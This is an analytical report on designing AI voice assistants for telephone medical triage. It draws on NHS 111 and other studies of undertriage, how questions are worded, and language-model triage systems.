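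The results for the sickest patients are less reassuring. On arrival, hospital staff rated 3,003 patients as needing immediate resuscitation or very urgent care. Call handlers had rated 52.5% of them as needing care within an hour, and clinicians only 23.2%. Clinicians had placed 493 (16.4%) below the six-hour level, compared with 159 for call handlers. Clinicians had given 202 patients the lowest rating, which covers self-care and advice to contact another service, while call handlers had given it to seven. Of the 493, more than a third were children under five, and half were admitted to hospital.

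The threshold rule helps to judge whether this trade-off was worthwhile. Clinicians put 50,444 fewer callers in the group needing care within two hours than the call handlers did. The next table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many fewer emergencies that group included and, for each of those, how many other callers the clinicians kept out of it.

| Who counts as an emergency | Emergencies lost | Others spared per emergency lost |
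|---|---|---|
| Anyone who attended an emergency department | 5,428 | 8 |
| Anyone admitted to hospital | 2,911 | 16 |
| Anyone rated very urgent or higher on arrival | 811 | 61 |

If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as making a needless referral, the trade-off is worthwhile only under the last definition, and only narrowly, because about one in seven of the patients who attended had no recorded rating. That definition is probably the most sensible of the three, since about two-thirds of the patients who attended an emergency department went home from it, and 59% of those admitted left hospital within a day. The calculation is also harsh on clinicians, because it counts an emergency as missed if they rated it as needing care in four to six hours.

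### Short calls, night calls and individual clinicians

Sexton and colleagues looked for patterns in potential undertriage, meaning calls that clinicians had rated below the six-hour level before the patient was admitted or rated very urgent on arrival. These made up 1.7% of all calls. When potential undertriage was measured by admissions, its odds were 1.71 times as high between midnight and 6 a.m. as in the afternoon, and 1.66 times as high in calls of up to five minutes as in calls of 10 to 15 minutes. Neither effect was clear when it was measured by the hospital's urgency rating. The researchers note that clinicians on short calls may have left some of the software's questions unanswered.

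The clinician who took the call mattered far more. Across the middle 95% of clinicians, the odds of potential undertriage for admitted patients differed by a factor of 16. If a clinician at the low end of this range undertriaged 0.5% of calls in this way, one at the high end would undertriage about 7.5% of similar calls. Among the three providers, one had odds more than five times another's, although all used the same software and a similar mix of staff. The clinicians who had taken the most calls did no better than the rest, and perhaps worse.

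An assistant's measured safety could therefore change when the clinicians' rota changes, so an operator can't treat clinician review as a fixed level of protection.

### What the cohort and the outcome leave out

The study includes only calls that handlers passed to a clinician. Sexton and colleagues cite older national figures in which handlers sent about 24% of callers directly to emergency care and gave another 15% self-care advice. The study excludes both groups, so its data omit many emergencies that handlers recognised and every emergency in which they gave only self-care advice. The 93.5% is therefore not the sensitivity of NHS 111's first stage. The specificity figures are probably too low, because the data also omit many callers whose problems handlers correctly judged to be harmless.

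The outcome measure favours the clinicians. A caller whom a clinician sends to hospital is likely to go, and then counts as a correct referral. The call handler's rating has less influence on whether the caller goes, because the clinician's advice replaces it. This effect must account for some of the clinicians' apparent skill in telling callers apart. It can't explain their lower sensitivity, because it would tend to raise it. Some patients will also have gone to hospital with a different problem.

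Death and organ support depend less on what the line advised. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* followed 40,261 NHS 111 callers for 30 days. Ambulance or urgent dispositions had a sensitivity of 74.2% and a specificity of 61.5% for these outcomes, so the line gave a low-urgency disposition to about a quarter of the patients who died or needed organ support. But only 1.3% of callers with low-urgency dispositions died or needed organ support, which is below the 2% threshold.

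The ambulance service looked much safer when judged by its sensitivity, which *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* reports as 95%, with a specificity of 17.2%. But its callers were sicker, and 3.5% of those who were sent no ambulance died or needed organ support. If an ambulance that day would have helped those patients, the service should have been even more cautious under the 2% rule. To check whether an assistant keeps to its threshold, an evaluator has to measure both its sensitivity and the risk among the callers it leaves at home.

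### A cautious first line with a clinician behind it

*Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*, which analysed the same calls as Sexton and colleagues, found that clinicians lowered the urgency call handlers had assigned to 74% of calls and raised it for 12%. Clinicians moved 17% of the callers rated as needing care within an hour down to the lowest level of urgency. They moved 9% of those rated as needing care within 24 hours up to two hours or less. Chest pain and breathlessness were the symptoms most strongly associated with an increase in urgency.

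An assistant in the first position needs a low threshold, and a recent test shows how a builder can get this wrong. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a text-based assistant from the company Verily on simulated patients. The limits, set before the test, were 5% for undertriage of urgent cases and 30% for overtriage. The assistant undertriaged 6.9% and overtriaged 11.0%, so it exceeded the first limit but stayed well below the second. A lower threshold might have met both limits if the model had rated the missed cases as at least doubtful. No modest change of threshold would have caught cases that it had rated as almost certainly harmless.

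### When the assistant should hand over

A red flag should end the assistant's questioning. If the caller's answer already justifies an ambulance, the call should go to the ambulance service, since waiting for a clinician only adds delay. The assistant can detect only red flags that it asks about or that the caller volunteers. England's separate Covid-19 phone line, which ran in 2020, used an algorithm that couldn't take other illnesses into account, according to *NHS 111's response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic*, an investigation by England's health safety body, HSSIB. Staff on the main NHS 111 line were supposed to pass callers with conditions such as diabetes to a clinician, but some of those callers never got a clinical assessment.

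An unclear problem is a reason to pass the call to a clinician, even if the caller has reported nothing alarming. The caller may be unable to name a main symptom, or the story may fit two protocols that lead to different dispositions. This doubt leaves the caller's estimated risk near the average for the line, which may already be too high for self-care under the threshold rule.

The assistant should pass the call to a clinician after a fixed number of failed attempts at the same safety question, such as two. If it keeps rephrasing the question, it will eventually get something it can record as an answer, but a frightened or exhausted caller may say "no" just to move on.

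The assistant should also put callers through to a person whenever they ask, without making them justify it. Some callers will hang up instead of asking. *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* (Lewis, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) examined 972,221 NHS 111 calls about children and found that 11% of callers ended the call before getting a recommendation. Many were probably worried parents with a fairly well child, but an assistant can't assume that, and a dropped call after a worrying answer should prompt a call back.

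### Whether the clinician may lower the urgency

Without downgrading, the English system would have tried to see 71% of these callers within two hours. Lewis and colleagues' study of children suggests that clinicians can often lower the urgency safely. Clinicians recommended care at home in 31% of their calls, compared with 0.9% for call handlers alone. Parents who got this advice from a clinician were less likely to take the child to an emergency department anyway, and hospitals were no more likely to admit the children who did attend. But handlers chose which calls to pass on, so the two groups of children may have differed in ways that weren't recorded.

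Clinicians gave the lowest rating to 202 very sick patients, which is a reason to put some restrictions on lowering the urgency of a call. A service could let clinicians raise the urgency freely but lower it only after speaking to the caller and completing the safety questions. If there is a red flag, it could also require a written reason or a second clinician. Given the sixteenfold spread, managers should compare each clinician's downgrades with what later happened to the patients.

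NHS England's standards focus on needless referrals. Its *Integrated urgent care key performance indicators 2025/26* sets a target of clinicians intervening in at least 95% of calls first assigned to one of the two less urgent ambulance categories, or 80% when calls directed to emergency treatment centres are included. None of the six indicators covers clinician checks on calls that handlers close with self-care advice. That may be tolerable where handlers rarely give such advice, but a service that adopted the same standards for an AI assistant would leave its most dangerous errors unchecked.

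### What happens when nobody is free

A handover rule depends on having enough staff to answer the calls. In March 2020 NHS 111 answered only about half of its calls, according to HSSIB. The Covid-19 line reserved clinicians for callers so ill that they had stopped all their usual activities. This was in effect a high threshold, though nobody had described it that way. HSSIB suggests that health leaders should explicitly state changes in risk tolerance during a crisis.

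Shortages also arise in ordinary weeks. The coroner's *Thomas Mallinson Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) describes a woman who sought a doctor's appointment for her husband, who had diabetes and kidney disease. The practice had no appointments and advised her to wait until after 6 p.m. to ring NHS 111, because an earlier call would be referred back to the practice. If an assistant passes callers to a service that is full, they could likewise be sent back and forth.

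Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson (2026), in *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*, followed 19,056 people in Bradford who hung up before triage. Those who later needed an emergency department reached it after a median of 10 hours, compared with eight for triaged callers. Only 5.8% made such a visit, compared with 18% of triaged callers, so many of those who hung up were probably less ill. An assistant that answers immediately would remove the initial queue, but if it refers callers cautiously, it may create a longer queue to speak to a clinician.

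If no clinician has called within the promised time, the safest rule is to keep the cautious disposition and either tell the caller to go to the emergency department or send an ambulance, according to the original rating. This is expensive, since four in five callers whom handlers rated as needing care within two hours didn't attend an emergency department. But otherwise callers are downgraded because of the queue, without anyone assessing them. Callers also need instructions for the wait. The Covid-19 line's script included a warning that a transfer could take a long time, and an instruction to hang up and dial 999 if callers felt faint or became too breathless to speak in sentences.

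### Autonomous advice or mandatory review

The case for letting an assistant advise alone starts with the present system, in which callers wait, clinicians are scarce, and clinicians' decisions vary greatly. Review by a clinician also doesn't guarantee safety. Two of the four men whose deaths HSSIB examined had received a call back from a clinician, and both stayed at home until they deteriorated. Call handlers already close some calls with self-care advice, so there is a precedent for trusting a well-governed algorithm with the mildest cases.

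The main argument for mandatory review is that the first stage performs badly by itself. Sexton and colleagues conclude that triage by call handlers can't be recommended as a stand-alone service, mainly because its low specificity would overwhelm emergency care with patients who don't need it. Making an assistant less cautious to avoid that problem would cause it to miss more emergencies, and Verily's assistant missed too many even in simulation. Patwardhan and colleagues also cite a stress test in which ChatGPT Health undertriaged emergencies. A clinician judging independently could also catch some of what the assistant misses.

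Because a missed emergency does so much more harm than a needless referral, the evidence favours checking self-care advice more strictly than referrals. The assistant could send callers to urgent care without review, but a clinician should confirm self-care advice before the caller acts on it, at least until the operator has followed up enough callers to know the risk. If handlers still end 15% of calls with self-care advice, reviewing all those calls would add about 7,000 a day to the 21,500 that English clinicians now take, an increase of a third. Clinicians could read the assistant's summary in less time than a call back takes, but they wouldn't learn from it what the assistant failed to ask.

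An operator could relax the requirement for one type of call at a time. If none of 150 callers with the same complaint turns out to have had an emergency, the upper 95% confidence limit for the risk is about 2%. A single emergency among them raises that limit above 3%. Even when the average risk is low, a few callers, such as the 71-year-old with stomach pain, can have a risk well above the threshold.

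## Designing the questions and the script

A low threshold can't help a caller whose danger never comes up in the call, and human triagers often don't ask the questions that would reveal it.

### What Dutch triagers left out

Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008), in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, used simulated callers to phone 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres with seven scripted cases. Each centre received each case three times over a year, for a total of 357 calls. The centres had agreed that they might be included in the study but did not know that they were, and none reported spotting a simulated caller.

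For each problem, a panel of family doctors listed 9 to 15 questions that a triager had to ask. The callers revealed the relevant facts only if the triager asked. Two medical students then compared each transcript with the list.

On average, triagers asked 21% of the required questions. They chose the right disposition in 58% of calls, too low an urgency in 41% and too high an urgency in 1%. Nearly half of the questions they asked were not on the panel's list. When a caller had a nosebleed, for example, triagers often asked about allergies or high blood pressure, which might help to explain the nosebleed but don't determine how urgent it is. They left out questions about bruises and the amount of blood lost, which do determine the urgency.

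### Why a right disposition can be luck

Six of the seven cases formed three pairs. The two cases in each pair differed only in the discriminating answer, the answer that separates a serious case from a harmless one.

In one pair, a parent calls about a five-year-old who has vomited three times and asks whether to give him paracetamol. The boy is behaving normally, has been drinking and has no fever, though he has a slight headache. In the harmless version, he has not hurt his head, and the panel considered self-care advice reasonable. In the serious version, he fell while playing that afternoon, which the parent remembers only if the triager asks about an injury. He has a swelling on the back of his head and should see a doctor the same evening.

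| Problem | Discriminating answer | Right disposition, harmless version | Right disposition, serious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child vomiting | Head injury a few hours ago | 96% | 2% |
| Adult with a nosebleed | Several new bruises | 96% | 2% |
| Adult with a fever | Irregular use of antimalarial drugs in the past two weeks | 94% | 22% |

The triagers gave nearly every caller with a vomiting child the same advice, which happened to be right for the harmless version of the case. An auditor who heard only the harmless calls would wrongly conclude that the centres handled vomiting children very well.

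The two percentages in each row are a specificity and a sensitivity. Their sum minus 100% is a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. It is 100% when the separation is perfect and zero when the disposition is unrelated to which version the caller presents. It is −2% for the vomiting child and for the nosebleed, and 16% for the fever.

The overall figure of 58% is no more reassuring. Four of the seven cases needed only self-care advice, so telling every caller to stay at home would have been right in 57% of calls.

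Triagers missed about nine in ten of the urgent calls. The paper's text gives the number handled correctly as 17 of 153, but its percentages for the separate cases imply about 13. For seven of the 17, the researchers could find no clinical reason for treating the call as urgent, so some of these successes may have been luck.

Asking more questions did not ensure the right disposition. One centre asked 42% of the required questions, twice the average, but reached the right disposition in only 52% of calls. A longer list helps only if it includes the question that distinguishes urgent cases from less urgent ones and the triager acts on the answer. For example, one triager heard about the bruises and told the caller that something might be wrong with their blood, but advised seeing a doctor the following week. Family doctors rang back six of the callers with fever who had mentioned antimalarial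 drugs, and advised four of them to look after themselves.

The 2% does not measure how often triagers miss head injuries today. Some real parents would mention the fall without prompting. None of the cases needed immediate care, and Derkx and colleagues note that triagers do better with very urgent problems. The Dutch centres have also adopted a national triage algorithm since then. But the study is a strong reason to check which questions an assistant asked as well as the disposition it reached, and developers can do this before launch by testing the assistant with paired cases.

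### Ordering and wording the questions

The assistant should ask about immediate danger first, as NHS Pathways does, so that it has already asked the most important questions if the line drops or the caller gives up. According to *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage*, Dutch triage nurses now begin by checking the patient's vital functions, and any instability triggers the highest urgency. They then choose one of 56 complaints, based on the symptom that seems most severe, and the algorithm sets the urgency after an average of about five more questions, as *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage* describes.

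Every extra question makes the caller more likely to hang up or stop paying attention. A script should therefore include a question only if some answer to it would change the disposition or the advice. By that test, the script for a caller with a nosebleed should leave out the question about allergies.

Each question should cover one thing, but written protocols often combine several. A sample question from the Schmitt-Thompson guidelines asks whether the patient is vomiting and whether the vomit contains red blood or black material that looks like coffee grounds, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once. A nurse can split this up while talking. If an assistant reads the whole question aloud and the caller answers "yes", nobody can tell which part the caller meant. The builder has to split each question like this into several spoken ones and have the software combine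 the answers.

Booker, Shaw and colleagues (2018), in *‘Primary care sensitive’ situations that result in an ambulance attendance*, analysed 48 British emergency calls turn by turn and found that questions offering two alternatives caused particular trouble. Callers also struggled with questions that required knowledge they didn't have. In 31 of the 48 calls, the caller was not the patient. A daughter in another room may need to go and ask her father whether his pain is spreading, and the script should give her time to do so.

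A plainly worded question is about something the caller can see or do. In a good example from the Dutch panel's list, triagers check for a stiff neck, which can be a sign of meningitis, by asking whether the child can touch his forehead to his knees. The same list has a question about "photophobia", but an assistant should instead ask whether bright light hurts the child's eyes.

Leading questions are dangerous because they make the reassuring answer the easiest one to give. "He hasn't hit his head, has he?" invites a worried parent to say no, and the record will then look as if the assistant had ruled out a head injury. "Has he had a fall or a knock to the head?" is safer. A language model that composes its own questions may use either form, so the builder should set the wording of safety questions in advance and let the model improvise only the rest of the conversation.

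This advice about wording is based more on reasoning and close study of conversations than on trials. *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres* (Fotland, Midtbø and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies, 40 of them purely qualitative. Qualitative studies can show how a badly worded question disrupts a call, but not how often it changes the disposition.

### An exit for problems that fit no protocol

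Some callers have a problem that no protocol covers. Unless the script has an option for these calls, whoever is using it has to pick a wrong protocol. Belgium's 1733 line for out-of-hours care has an "unclear problem" option, but its operators, most of whom have no medical background, at first used it far too often. According to Schoenmakers, Delmeiren and colleagues (2021), in *The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium*, operators in a trial run put 30% of calls under this option, but only 11.9% of those calls were really unclear. In the others, either no suitable protocol existed or the operator had made a mistake.

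The designers added protocols for common primary-care problems, trained the operators and renamed the exit "unwell for no clear reason". In the first half of 2018, operators used it for 756 of 11,622 calls, or 6.5%. The researchers listened to 164 of these calls and agreed with its use in 64%, partly because some protocols were still missing, including one for adults with a fever. In 31% of the reviewed calls, the operator had missed a keyword that pointed to a more specific protocol.

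The exit was fairly safe because operators sent 96% of these callers to a family doctor on duty, some of them urgently. The researchers judged 10% of the calls to be undertriaged, which was within their limit of 15%, though that limit is generous. In 13 of the 17 undertriaged calls, the operator should have used a different protocol.

An assistant needs the same kind of exit so that it can pass unclear calls to a clinician, and the line's operator should track how often the assistant uses it. A high rate probably means that protocols are missing or that the assistant chooses badly between them. A rate near zero is also suspicious, because some callers have problems that fit none of the protocols.

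### The wrong protocol and the rigid script

Schoenmakers and colleagues also checked 202 calls that operators had assigned to a specific primary-care protocol. The operators had chosen the right protocol in only 62% of them. In 28% of the calls, the protocol was wrong but the level of care was right, so an auditor who checked only the level of care would have missed these mistakes. The researchers judged 11% of the calls undertriaged.

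A second check gave a much better result. Family doctors assessed 250 patients whom the line had sent to them and thought that only two needed a higher level of care. But the check left out callers who were not sent to a family doctor or did not turn up. The doctors also made their judgment before the consultation, after asking only why the patient had come.

Nurses can choose the wrong starting point as well. In *The impact of using computer decision-support software in primary care*, Murdoch, Barnes and colleagues studied 22 triage calls at one English practice, ten of them with a video of the nurse's screen. The nurses had to pick one symptom to start the software, even when the patient described several. After that, they rarely left the software's path to follow up the patient's own concerns. *Process evaluation for complex interventions in health services research* gives the example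 of a woman who described pain that had moved across her back over several weeks. The software required one symptom in one place on that day, so the nurse recorded pain in the lower back, and the record did not show that it had moved.

The way questions are asked also affects what callers say. In *Exploring two-step and one-step urgent care telephone triage*, a British interview study, one patient compared the first stage of NHS 111 to talking to a computer and described the questions as "tap, tap, tap". Patients said they felt unable to ask their own questions. Another patient realised that a clinician might be working through set questions but still felt the call was a conversation. A call with a fixed set of questions can therefore feel natural, provided the caller has room to add things.

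Callers often say something important that fits none of the available answers. In one call that Booker and colleagues analysed, a caller said of their 88-year-old father, "I don't like the look of him at all". The call-taker then asked for symptoms. An assistant could also ask for symptoms without recording the most useful thing the caller said, that someone who knew the patient well thought he had got much worse.

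Scripts that handle such answers badly may also cause overtriage. Booker and colleagues studied only calls that led to an ambulance for a problem that a family doctor could probably have managed, and 14 of the 48 patients went to hospital. Because the researchers selected calls this way, the study can't show how often awkward questions lead to needless ambulances.

### William Mead and the questions nobody asked

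William Mead, a 12-month-old from Cornwall, died of sepsis in December 2014 after a long chest infection. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. His mother had rung NHS 111 the day before, after he had been vomiting, according to RCNi's *Mother of baby who died of sepsis*.

NHS England's investigation concluded that NHS Pathways had limited sensitivity to the red flags for sepsis. Pulse's *NHS 111 ‘not sensitive enough’ to pick up potentially fatal conditions* quotes the investigation's finding that structured questions do not easily identify "subtle changes" in a child who is getting worse. In the House of Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 26th January 2016* (2016), an opposition speaker said that one gap concerned a fall in temperature from very high to low. Such a fall can be a sign of sepsis, but if a parent describes only the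 child's current temperature, it may sound as if the fever has gone.

The Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told the House that call advisers learned not to deviate from their script. The investigators wanted advisers to learn when to probe further, how to recognise a complex call and when to bring in a clinician. BBC News' *NHS 111 'missed chances to save sepsis baby William Mead'* reports that they also thought a medically trained person would probably have recognised William's cries as a child in distress.

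That last judgment benefits from hindsight. A doctor had spoken to the family on the night before William died and thought it safe to leave him until morning because he was sleeping peacefully. Family doctors had seen him six times in the preceding months without recognising how serious his chest infection was. The investigation found missed opportunities at several points, not only in the script.

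NHS England's *Response to the Recommendations in the William Mead Root Cause Analysis* (2016) lists the changes to NHS Pathways that followed in May 2016:

- For babies and toddlers, a new question covers whether the child is "severely ill" and has cold hands or feet.
- For a child under one who is cool, cold or clammy with no other symptoms, the software can't give a disposition less urgent than an emergency department within an hour.
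- For children aged one to five, call handlers get better guidance on the question about confusion, and a positive answer leads to urgent primary care within two hours at the latest.

These changes might not have helped William. The rule for children under one applies only if the child has no other symptoms, and at 12 months he was just too old for it. The question about cold hands and feet depends on whether the child is "severely ill", which many parents ring to find out. None of the three changes covers a fall in temperature.

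Adding questions after each death also makes the script longer. In the same debate, Hunt promised algorithms that were more sensitive to sepsis and complained that callers faced "a barrage of questions", some of which seemed meaningless. Gisela Stuart, who had set up NHS Direct as a minister, said a meningitis case was one of the first to prompt a review of that service's algorithms. She warned that revising the algorithms would not be enough this time either.

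A few general questions may uncover more than a long list of specific ones. "How has he changed since this morning?" could bring out a falling temperature, unusual sleepiness or something the designers hadn't thought of. NHS England also planned to look into an opening question about recent contact with health services, which might have revealed William's repeated visits to the doctor. It wanted call handlers to check that they had understood the caller's concerns and that the caller found the disposition reasonable. An assistant can ask all of these questions, but it needs a rule for acting on the answers. If a parent says that the child is getting worse or that the advice seems wrong, the call should go to a clinician, even if the answers to the specific questions were all reassuring.

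### A model that triages freely, or one that executes a guideline

*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model that triages from its general training with a system that makes the model follow the Schmitt-Thompson guidelines for adults.

ALLMTS first extracts the patient's age, sex and main problem from a nurse's written note. A search narrows 314 guidelines to 50, and the model picks one. The model then marks each question in that guideline true or false. The software goes through the answers from the most urgent level to the least, and the first true answer determines the disposition. The model never chooses the disposition, so an auditor can trace each result to a particular question. Some true answers send the case to another guideline, and if no answer is true, the system gives no disposition.

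The researchers tested several methods on the same 50 written scenarios, all using the language model GPT-5.2.

| Method | Right disposition | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model triages freely | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Model reads the chosen guideline, then decides | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| ALLMTS executes the guideline | 98% | 2% | 0% |

Five expert nurses chose the right disposition 94.4% of the time on these scenarios. On a larger set of 566 scenarios, ALLMTS was right 95% of the time and the free model 47%. Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right guideline to read. Making it answer every question added four percentage points on the small set and five on the large one.

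The free model's errors were mostly consistent. When the researchers ran it ten times on the 50 scenarios with only five levels of urgency, it got 12 of them wrong every time. Taking the majority answer from repeated runs would not have corrected those errors.

The comparison favours ALLMTS, as Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge. The publisher of the guidelines wrote the scenarios, and each one tests a particular guideline question. A model without the guidelines could give a sensible disposition and still be marked wrong because the publisher sets the thresholds differently. When that model had only five levels of urgency to choose from, its accuracy on the 50 scenarios rose to 66%. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better without a guideline.

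On two sets of cases that other researchers had written, ALLMTS was right only 41% and 58% of the time. Clinical experts judged that those cases couldn't be settled under the guidelines without asking the patient for more information. ALLMTS couldn't ask, and it treats anything missing from the note as absent, which would repeat the Dutch triagers' mistake. If a nurse's note on the vomiting boy doesn't mention a head injury, the system will treat him as having none. The researchers are developing an interactive version that can record an answer as unknown and then ask the caller or pass the case to a nurse.

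### A model trained on compiled guidance

In *Guideline-as-Oracle*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the guidance into the model's training instead. They condensed material from the American Academy of Ophthalmology into a table of 70 rules for eye problems and used it to label 3,000 synthetic triage conversations. They then trained a fairly small language model on the nurse's side of the conversations. The model chooses its own questions and states the disposition directly, so nothing forces it to apply a particular rule.

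They tested it in typed conversations with 201 simulated patients, 42 of whom had emergencies. Another language model played the patients, using details from public Reddit posts.

| Model acting as the nurse | Agreement with the reference disposition | Emergencies recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 61.7% | 4 of 42 (9.5%) |
| Small model after training | 74.1% | 29 of 42 (69.0%) |
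| GPT-5.5, triaging freely | 75.1% | 27 of 42 (64.3%) |
| GPT-5.5 with the 70 rules | 67.7% | 28 of 42 (66.7%) |
| "Routine" for every patient | 55.7% | 0 of 42 |

The last row supports the same lesson as the Dutch study. The untrained model agreed with the reference only six percentage points more often than a rule that ignored the patient, and it missed nine in ten emergencies.

In one pair of conversations, a patient reported new floaters in one eye after a gas bubble had gone away. The untrained model asked about flashes and loss of vision but never about recent surgery, and rated the case urgent. The trained model asked about operations in the past six weeks, learned of a recent procedure for a detached retina, and rated the case an emergency. A single example can't show that better questions explain the whole improvement.

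The training data included pairs of conversations that differed in one decisive fact, much like the Dutch paired cases. Removing or replacing these pairs changed agreement by at most two cases in 201, though the test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Wang and colleagues also tried adding a stage of training that rewarded the model partly for reaching the right disposition. Afterwards, 40% of its conversations ended without a disposition. That experiment started from a different model than the one in the table, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, a builder who rewards only the final answer can't be sure the model will learn to ask good questions.

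These figures do not establish that the system is clinically safe. The researchers decided the reference dispositions themselves, without an independent panel of clinicians, and the same 201 cases had influenced the rules and the choice of model. They state that the system must not guide care. Even by the study's own standard, the system missed 13 of 42 emergencies.

GPT-5.2 mostly overtriaged when it read complete notes, whereas GPT-5.5 missed more than a third of emergencies in conversation. The models, medical problems and reference answers all differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the writer of a complete note has already found the important facts, which a model in conversation has to find itself. A good score on written cases is so far weak evidence about an assistant that must ask its own questions, and neither study tested speech.

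In the most promising design for a voice assistant, a language model handles the conversation, and fixed rules determine which facts it must collect and what follows from them. Guideline execution provides the fixed rules, but it needs a way to handle missing answers.

### One call under a fixed rule

Suppose the parent of the vomiting five-year-old calls such an assistant. The software holds the required questions for vomiting in children and records each answer as yes, no or unknown, starting with unknown. An answer that signals danger leads to the disposition attached to it. The software doesn't allow self-care advice while any required answer is unknown. If the assistant fails twice to get a usable answer, it passes the call to a clinician.

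The parent asks about paracetamol and says the boy vomited a few minutes ago. The assistant first checks that he is awake and behaving normally. It then asks, one at a time, about blood in the vomit, drinking, passing urine, fever, rash and pain. After a few minutes, the record includes these answers.

| Required fact | What the parent said | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual behaviour | He is his normal self | No |
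| Blood in the vomit | None | No |
| Not drinking or passing urine | He drank normally and passed urine an hour ago | No |
| Fever or rash | Neither | No |
| Headache | A slight one | Yes, mild |
| Recent head injury | Not yet discussed | Unknown |

Almost everything sounds reassuring, so many triagers would already have sent the boy home, and a language model without the fixed rule might do the same. The rule blocks that advice because one answer is still unknown, so the assistant has to ask, "Has he had a fall or a knock to the head today or yesterday?"

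The parent now remembers that the child fell while playing, cried a lot, and has a swelling on the back of his head. The software records a yes, and the disposition changes to an assessment by a doctor the same evening. In the harmless version, the parent says no, and the same rule permits self-care advice after the remaining questions are answered.

Suppose instead that the boy spent the afternoon with his grandmother and the parent says, "Not that I know of." The software should record the answer as unknown. The assistant can ask whether the grandmother is there or can be reached by phone. If not, the call goes to a clinician with the missing fact marked in the summary.

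At ten seconds each, 15 questions would take two and a half minutes, about half the length of an average call to the Danish nurses. The assistant can save time by accepting facts that the parent volunteers, but it shouldn't combine several questions into one, because the parent might answer "no" without considering every symptom.

Fixed dispositions also guard against the error of the triager who heard about the bruises and advised waiting a week. But they work only if the right question is on the list. If the parent had mentioned the headache first, the assistant might have opened a headache protocol, so every protocol must ask about head injury where the answer could change the disposition. The list will still miss some dangers, so before giving any advice the assistant should also ask what has changed and what worries the parent most.

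## Understanding the caller by sound alone

Asking the right question protects a caller only if the assistant understands the answer. Human triagers often struggle with this, because callers may be frightened, be calling for someone else or speak little of the triager's language. A voice assistant has the same difficulties, and its software also has to recognise the words.

### What a phone line removes and what it keeps

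Over the phone, a triager can't see that a patient is grey and sweating, press on a painful stomach or look at a rash. In the studies that Fotland and colleagues reviewed, triagers said they depended completely on the caller's description and found rashes and children's symptoms especially hard to picture. *Pre-Hospital Stroke Care beyond the MSU* cites a Copenhagen study in which live video changed dispatchers' assessment of the patient in 51.1% of cases. This suggests how much staff miss when they can only listen, although a changed assessment isn't necessarily a better one.

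Besides the caller's words, a triager may hear a patient stop for breath mid-sentence, slurred speech, a child's cry or someone shouting in the background. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examined 831 Norwegian stroke patients whom emergency operators had assessed first. Of the symptoms and other factors studied, only speech disturbance was clearly linked to the right response. It affected 65% of the patients who got that response and 48% of the others. Operators may have heard the slurring themselves, but families may also have reported it or called sooner because of it. Any call made more than 24 hours after the stroke began counted as a failure, so calling sooner would strengthen the link.

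Some triagers deliberately listen to the patient's breathing, or ask someone in the room to do a simple examination. A transcript loses sounds such as breathing, which is one reason Chen, Wang and colleagues built a Mandarin model that takes in speech directly (*SpeechMedAssist*, 2026). But they trained it on synthetic speech made from written consultations, which is unlikely to include a real patient's laboured breathing. A vendor who claims that an assistant detects breathlessness should demonstrate it on recordings of breathless people. Without that evidence, the assistant should ask whether the patient can finish a sentence without stopping for breath.

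### What makes callers hard to understand

Triagers told researchers that language barriers led to misunderstandings and made decision software harder to use. In two observational studies that Fotland and colleagues reviewed, callers who weren't fluent trusted the service less and were less satisfied with it. Staff may also treat these callers worse. *How parents express their worry in calls to a medical helpline* examined 54 calls about children who later spent at least a day in hospital. Parents with a foreign accent often rated their worry as high, and staff often ignored or interrupted them.

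An assistant won't lose patience with an accent, but it will cut off a caller who is searching for a word if its software treats a short pause as the end of the caller's turn. Builders should allow longer pauses after safety questions, even if the conversation feels slower.

Callers who speak for someone else give second-hand information, which triagers found hard to trust. Its quality depends on how physically close the caller is to the patient and how close their relationship is. Parents said that fear affected how they described a child's symptoms. The assistant should therefore ask whether the patient is in the room and can speak. It should also record who supplied each important fact, because the patient's reported words ("He says the pain is unbearable") are different evidence from the caller's own impression ("I think he's in pain").

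Strong emotion makes it harder for callers to think, listen, describe symptoms and follow instructions. Triagers responded by speaking calmly and sometimes by pausing the conversation. At times they also spoke faster to show they understood how serious the problem was. A synthetic voice with one fixed pace cannot adjust to the caller in these ways.

Some callers sound calmer than their symptoms warrant. Triagers thought that older people, men and people in rural areas tended to play down serious symptoms. Other callers admitted exaggerating because they felt they had to justify the call. Most of this evidence, like the evidence on how to word questions, comes from qualitative studies.

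### Showing staff how worried the caller is

If callers' own judgment is informative, a service could ask them how worried they are. *Impact of caller's degree-of-worry on triage response* (Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of this on a Copenhagen helpline, where nurses and doctors take about a million calls a year. For just over two weeks in early 2017, an automated message asked callers to rate their worry from 1 to 5 before they spoke to anyone. About a third agreed. A computer then randomised 11,413 calls, showing the rating on the nurse's or doctor's screen in half of them and hiding it in the rest.

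Staff sent 53.6% of callers for a face-to-face consultation when they could see the rating and 52.5% when they couldn't (odds ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.14). The researchers had expected staff who saw the rating to send fewer. The published counts are consistent with a true difference anywhere from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of three, so a large reduction is unlikely.

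It is less clear whether the rating could be useful, because many staff didn't use it. In spot checks, at least 82% of staff knew about the study and where to find the rating. But in 13 interviews afterwards, staff said they often missed it on crowded screens. Some didn't trust callers' ratings, and many believed they could already hear how worried a caller was.

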